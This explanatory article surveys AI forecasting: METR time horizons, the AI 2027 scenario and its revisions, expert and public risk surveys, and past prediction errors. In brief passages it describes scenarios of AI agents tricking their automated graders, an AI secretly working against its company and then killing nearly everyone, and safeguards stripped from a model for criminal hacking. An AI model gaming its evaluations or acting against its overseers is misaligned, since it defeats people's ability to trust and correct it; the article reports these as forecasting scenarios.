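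OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks allow a rough comparison. Fitting a curve like METR's to the rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, so progress on real work was also fast, but the October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

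The 80% horizon on the same two curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are extrapolated far from curves with only two points each, but the small increase agrees with Naam, who finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart would predict. The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Alternatively, staff may have given them harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

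Naam also concludes that charts based on benchmarks badly misstate how fast AI will improve. Whether they do depends a lot on which success rate matters. An 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that wants to stop checking its agents' work, while a 50% horizon is more relevant to one that can cheaply run an agent several times and keep the best result.

People nevertheless now often cite METR's chart as evidence that AI will rapidly replace office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. The AI Futures Project has called the measure the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

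### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project used time horizons in *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company month by month. In the story, the company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and uses it to automate AI research, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year.

AI 2027 supported its story with two calculations. One extended METR's trend to find when AI would match the best human programmers. The other estimated how much each kind of AI would speed up research, and therefore how soon the next kind would follow. One guess was that superhuman coders would make AI research about 5 times faster and superhuman AI researchers about 25 times faster.

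The first calculation gave a lot of weight to the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last because it may require fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require learning something new.

A physicist who blogs as titotal attacked this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

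*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = 10*D*

With *D* = 4, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. A model that starts at 15 minutes reaches 2,000 hours in about 30 months, and one that starts at 15 seconds takes about 35. Making the starting horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the result by only about five months, so the forecast date depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past progress poorly, and that a graph the forecasters used to promote the forecast did not come from their actual model. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was far below the four hours that the curve showed for the end of that year.

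The criticism is a strong argument against the model, whose formula makes growth infinite on a fixed date. It is a weaker argument against the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth, because the doubling time later fell from about seven months to 3.6.

The authors accepted some of the criticism and replaced the model around the start of 2026. The new one first forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their dates have moved later and then earlier again:

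| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027, in the story |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |

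The milestones differ, so the table gives only the direction of the changes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April revision partly to new data, which reduced Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

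By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead themselves doubted this step. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear which horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now prefer to extend the trend in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1. If programmers work three times as fast (an invented figure), uplift minus 1 is 2. If that doubles every six months, it reaches 16 after 18 months, and programmers work 17 times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about, but the data come largely from employees' impressions of their own productivity.

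### The November revision

The latest change came after METR spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that using AI in the research caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

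Lifland and colleagues worked out from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent improvements in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does gave late 2027, and the trend in employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028.

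They also kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a standard way to update a forecast, but it assumes that the model is right and only its inputs were wrong. Fewer than one in 25 simulations matched what happened, so the model may well be wrong in some other way. They list several possible faults but could not settle on one. When they also required the simulations to match their estimate of a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later.

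The methods agree fairly well, but that is weaker support than it looks, because several use data from the same company and all depend on METR's finding that progress has sped up. Outsiders can't check that finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison.

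The authors now also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, again if nobody deliberately slows down. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier. thezvi's response to one heavily redacted study seems more sensible, though it still leaves 2027 as a serious possibility.

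### Scenarios without a single date

*AI 2027* follows one course of events, which it treats as plausible enough to date by month. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios, each with two endings, and does not predict which will happen.

The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research quickly leads to autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools, and in whether one organisation dominates advanced AI or several compete. CFG lists the assumptions behind each scenario so that readers can watch for the ones that fail.

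In the slowest scenario, Plateau, developers run short of good training data, agents learn to trick their automated graders, and investment mostly stops. In early 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt to train a better model, using five times more computation than any public model has used. In one ending the result is disappointing, AI shares crash, and people gradually find good uses for cheap, modest tools. In the other, the attempt partly succeeds, and a rival publishes a similar model with safeguards against misuse. A research group removes the safeguards, and by 2028 criminals are using the model for automated hacking that overwhelms small companies and local governments.

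In Big AI, agents are much more capable but still need human supervision, and a few companies control them. The endings differ in who holds power. In one, agents that work around the clock drive growth at the expense of human labour. In another, a handful of firms become too powerful for even governments to challenge.

In the second ending of Plateau, AGI never arrives but the damage is still severe, an outcome that would be easy to miss in a forecast that gives only a date for AGI. A government can use a set of scenarios like this to look for measures that would help in most of them, such as better defences against hacking, without first deciding how fast AI will improve.

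The set's weakness is that it rests only on its authors' judgement. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell how much of a government's attention each scenario deserves. Events may also combine branches in a way that no scenario describes. In Plateau, the largest public models of mid-2026 take well over 10²⁷ operations to train, and their abilities level off anyway. Kaplan reports that some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a tenth of that.

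### From ability to effects on people

Cotra wanted to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but her calculation gives only the year in which someone could afford to train such an AI. She assumed that the change would follow. METR's curve relates the length of a task to AI's success at it, and the AI Futures Project's model forecasts only what AI can do. Neither includes hospitals, elections, wages or the chance that people could switch an AI off.

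The delay between an AI ability and its effects can easily be longer than the differences between the methods' dates. In the example above, using a seven-month doubling time instead of a 3.6-month one delays a 2,000-hour horizon by 21 months. Economic effects can take decades to follow an ability, as they did with electric power. The delay before a loss of control could be far shorter, but a trend in task length can't establish the length of either delay.

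*AI 2027* has two endings, which share the same dates and quantitative model until the autumn of 2027, when an AI company finds evidence that its AI is working against it. In one ending, a committee votes to carry on, and the AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and people survive and become extremely rich.

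## What do experts and the public expect when they are surveyed?

Researchers can ask people directly how likely AI is to cause job losses or deaths, which trends in AI's abilities don't show. In the newest large survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2042. Other panels expect later dates and lower risks, and much of the disagreement comes from who answered and how the questions were worded.

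### The AI Impacts surveys

In an early poll by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has put nearly the same questions to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times:

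| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI by | Years away | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 5% or 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% or 10% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

Where the last column has two figures, different versions of the question had different medians. The date for the 2022 survey comes from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022); a later calculation gives 2060.

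AI Impacts published the newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results in detail.

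The forecast for full automation of labour has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 and then 2098. The gap between it and the HLMI forecast has shrunk from about a century to 56 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers to both questions into one forecast. For the newest survey, this would give a median between 2042 and 2098. That range probably summarises the researchers' beliefs more fairly than 2042 alone.

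All three revisions to the HLMI date made it earlier. Researchers may have been slow to respond to AI progress, since forecasters who had used all the information they had would revise in either direction about equally often. But three revisions are too few to show this, and different people answered each time. In 2023 AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, which could explain part of that year's jump.

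The 2024 answers are now two years old, and newer surveys of researchers are much smaller. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI fairly loosely, as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could shift the combined 47% by about ten percentage points in either direction.

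### What the 10% means

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. In 2024 the median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high answers. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

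About three quarters of researchers put the risk at 1% or more, which is a very high chance of losing everything. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is fair only as a description of their estimates of how large the risk is.

The median for this question doubled from 5% in 2023, but that may reflect a small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

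The other two versions are narrower. One covers extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the other covers extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Neither can be more likely than the general outcome, which includes both. Yet in 2023 one of the narrower versions had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general one. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result shows that these numbers are rough.

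News reports often shorten the survey question to "extinction". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 that all gave a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace acknowledges that this can mislead, because nobody knows how much of that probability refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

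Most researchers also worry more about other problems than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% of the 2024 respondents thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and, without contradiction, worry more about problems that seem certain.

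The researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. But 72% wanted more research into AI safety.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of respondents to the 2016 survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% thought it was likely to be. But the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within thirty years of HLMI.

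### Who answers the surveys

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey, and in 2024 about 90% did not. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. If so, the results exaggerate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also paid respondents, typically $50, so that people without a special interest would take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few could have quit in protest at the extinction questions. A response rate of around 10% is normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%.

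The survey's most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median risk they gave was 5%, the same as among all respondents, so people with a strong interest in AI risk did not produce that median. Researchers who find the subject silly may still have declined to take part, though the vague invitation makes this less likely.

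A simple calculation shows how much bias it would take to change the 2024 result. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were one and a half times as likely to respond as the rest (an invented figure). They made up 51% of respondents, so their share of all the researchers invited would be

(0.51 / 1.5) / (0.51 / 1.5 + 0.49) ≈ 41%

The median would then fall below 10%, but two in five researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more. The median would fall below 1% only if researchers who put the risk at 1% or more were over three times as likely to respond as the others. The finding that many AI researchers see a serious risk is therefore more robust than the exact median.

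Not all the known biases exaggerate concern. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier and gave higher estimates of risk. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its list from.

Interviews with those researchers also have a selection problem. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade found interviewees through its own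 contacts, and mostly those with something to say agreed to talk. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many.

How people are asked to answer may affect the results even more than who answers. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than other respondents'. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

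AI Impacts answers that a researcher who meant a tiny probability would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. This defence is reasonable, but the experiment is still a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers every month. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and described its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell whether they have changed their minds. AI Impacts cannot do this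 because it surveys a new sample each time.

In April and May 2026, panellists again answered a question from the previous summer about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. So they thought AI was about as likely to match or exceed agriculture's impact as to match electricity's.

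The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, though most individuals changed their answers very little. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

### A worked example with AGI dates

In the same survey, LEAP asked when AI would outperform a strong professional in every mostly non-physical occupation. "Strong" means better than 90% of the people in that occupation in 2025. The AI must do this on at least 90% of the professional's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

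The institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. But that date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The overall chance of AGI by year *t* is

P(AGI by *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

By 2050 the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall median at about 2057. The same method puts the overall 25% point at around 2042 instead of 2039.

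The calculation combines the median answers as if one expert had given them all, although the expert with the median answer to the 80% question may not have given the median dates. The result is still a better estimate than 2050 of the year by which the panel thinks AGI is 50% likely.

LEAP's experts date AGI about fifteen years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts found for HLMI, though their date might be expected to be earlier. LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered more than a year later, after a period of fast AI progress. Some of the gap probably comes from the method, since LEAP lets people say that AGI may not arrive this century, while the curves that AI Impacts fits always rise towards 100%. The two groups may also disagree.

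### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP's first report contained a more serious problem of wording. LEAP had asked experts what share of its panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, but the report described this as the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the claim in a blog post.

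Forecasters use questions of this kind when nothing official will settle the answer, since the panel can later vote on what happened. The trouble is that an expected share of votes can't be turned into a probability without more information. Consider two panellists who both answer 23%:

- One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will call it rapid, and otherwise none will.
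- The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

One panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and another gives it no chance. The institute corrected its report after criticism from the blogger titotal and others. According to the new text in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say progress was rapid.

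The 2026 question on AGI also relies on a vote, but respondents estimate the chance that more than half the panel will agree, which is a true probability. The resulting date is still when most panellists recognise AGI, which could be some time after AGI first exists, or before it if their standards are too low.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

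| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Respondents estimate that the risk by 2050 or 2100 is about five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slower progress. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation, for example, or more tension between countries, and their estimates would reflect those differences too. Slowing AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth.

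If the risk under moderate progress is between the two, the overall chance by 2100 is between 2% and 10%. That is lower than the 10% median in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, but the figures cover different outcomes. LEAP counts catastrophes that kill one in ten people, which AI Impacts does not. AI Impacts counts a permanent loss of human power even if nobody dies, and its question has no time limit.

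The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

LEAP's forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031. Experts most often expected the cause to be either errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

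They also gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

### Health, wealth and happiness

The next survey covered possible benefits, using the same kind of scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these medians for the experts:

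| Measure | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

In a scenario of rapid AI progress, experts expected advanced economies to grow by about 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% in recent decades. They expected poorer economies to grow by about 6%, close to their rate in the 2000s. Some thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

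These gains are large but far smaller than those in the most optimistic forecasts. Amodei imagines lifespans of about 150 years and 20% growth in poorer countries. Some economic models produce growth above 30% once machines can do nearly all work, which they can by 2030 in LEAP's rapid scenario. The panel's 5% forecast may be lower because respondents expect the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe to hold growth back for decades, or because they did not follow the scenario through to its consequences. They gave a one in ten chance of growth reaching 10% or more in advanced economies.

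Few respondents expected people to feel much better about their lives. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI progresses. Respondents pointed out that the score had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. If it responds so little to major events, a flat forecast is weak evidence about whether AI would improve people's lives.

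### Economists

Economists are more cautious about growth than people who work in AI. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point above typical official forecasts for the medium run.

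The answers changed a lot when respondents had to assume rapid AI progress. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that growth could then reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would be working or looking for work. Even so, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4%, according to Klement, who suspects them of promoting their own business.

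Klement concludes that the economic impact will be "moderate at best". That understates the rapid scenario, because an economy growing at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. But 4% is still far too low to count as an economic explosion. The sample of 69 economists is small, and most of the disagreement was within the groups, so the differences between the groups' medians deserve little weight.

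### The MIT and Queensland study

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to question 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. This one ran for three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

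The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 without further action. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Assuming cost-effective countermeasures, the experts still put five risks above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

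The researchers warn against combining the 18 risks into one number because the categories overlap. Suppose each risk were exactly 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if all 18 described the same event, but 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent. The study gives no way to choose between these totals.

The $100 billion threshold also makes "catastrophe" much broader than it sounds. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. LEAP's experts gave a one in four chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, reported losses will reach at least $93 billion in 2031. A very bad year for cybercrime could therefore come close to the study's threshold without any deaths.

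Even with that broad definition, the Delphi experts seem more pessimistic than LEAP's. LEAP's figures imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with a lower threshold for deaths (50) and the same threshold for financial damage. The Delphi experts gave each of 18 separate risks a more than 10% chance by 2030. The difference may come partly from the Delphi study's inclusion of severe damage to democracy or privacy, and partly from its choice of experts, who specialise in assessing AI risks and are probably more worried than most people in the field.

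### The public

In September 2026, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that this includes 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about the risk. Overall, 48% of respondents supported a pause in AI development, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want one.

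The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, is an overstatement, since the largest of the three groups saw only a moderate risk. The timing may also have raised the numbers, because the AI researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned on 8 September with a public warning that spread widely, and Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before polling began.

Many people were already worried a year earlier. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. Of those surveyed, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to advance beyond human control. The poll's wording differs from Politico's, so we can't tell from the two whether concern has grown.

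Members of the public on LEAP seem much less worried than the polls suggest. They put the chance that an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%, compared with the experts' 62%. Anyone who gives that answer can't consistently think AI will probably destroy humanity by 2050. The polls set no such date, which may explain part of the difference. Pollsters also offer answers such as "somewhat likely", which people may choose to express worry, while LEAP participants must give a number. The polls are probably better evidence of how people feel about AI than of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

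The public expects slower progress than experts do. The median member of the public on LEAP expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public was also less optimistic about the results, with 42% expecting AI's effect on the US over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. When the Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 2025, Portfolio reports, 17% of US adults expected a positive effect, compared with 56% of AI experts. The expert figures are nearly the same in both surveys, but the public figures differ by 25 percentage points, so LEAP's members of the public may not be typical of the country.

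The gap is even wider between the public and people who build AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the study. By 2030, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

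Anthropic's staff see unreleased models and use AI heavily, so they may know something the public doesn't. Their careers, and often their money, also depend on AI's success, and many of them do the kind of computer work that AI is best at. Their expectations about their own jobs could therefore be right but a poor guide to other people's jobs.

Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. So the two groups seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will be, and much less about what capable AI would do to employment.

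## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Prominent researchers in the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated AI progress, while most forecasters since 2022 have underestimated it. Forecasts of how AI would change jobs and politics have more often overstated its effects. This record makes it easier to judge current disagreements, such as the one between Anthropic's staff and the public about what AI will do by 2030.

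### Early predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original text of Simon's 1960 prediction for Open Philanthropy and found that Simon also expected people to keep many jobs. Machines would take the work in which they had the largest cost advantage, and people would keep some manual work, some problem solving and some face-to-face services. People often quote the prediction as pure hype, but Simon's forecast about employment looks much more sensible in this context. His forecast about what machines would be able to do was still wrong, since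 no machine in 1980 could do most of what people did at work.

Muehlhauser also doubts a famous quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many other errors. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

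In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. He made the case for such an explosion in a 1965 paper, and by 1970 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to match adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. About three in five were wrong to expect it by 2022, though those who expected it later may still be right.

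Some of the optimism came from chess. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue could only play chess. People are now tempted to make a similar inference from AI's success in mathematics, with better reason, because current models can also do many other things.

### Always twenty years away

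Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. The predicted date was most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

Researchers take little risk when they predict that AI will arrive soon enough to make their work seem important but late enough that the prediction probably won't be proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

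There is a good general reason to expect poor forecasts about AI. Experts develop sound judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback.

Their finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's came from a spreadsheet error. They had mistaken a column on how people reached their predictions for a record of who was an expert, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. When Armstrong recounted, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Predictions do therefore cluster in that range, but most strongly among AGI researchers, many of whom probably chose the field because they thought AGI was near.

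If the predicted date for AI keeps moving later, that is a reason to distrust the next prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Someone who said in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting 2027 to 2037, which overlaps with many current forecasts.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Over the next ten years, the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10%, Fortune (2026) reports, and there is still a large shortage. The forecast may have made the shortage slightly worse. Someone who works in the field wrote in The New Republic that they knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

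Hinton explained the mistake in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had not considered that demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper readings lead to more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because he was thinking of a former student who didn't much like people and spent all day reading scans. Other radiologists also have duties such as discussing treatment with patients.

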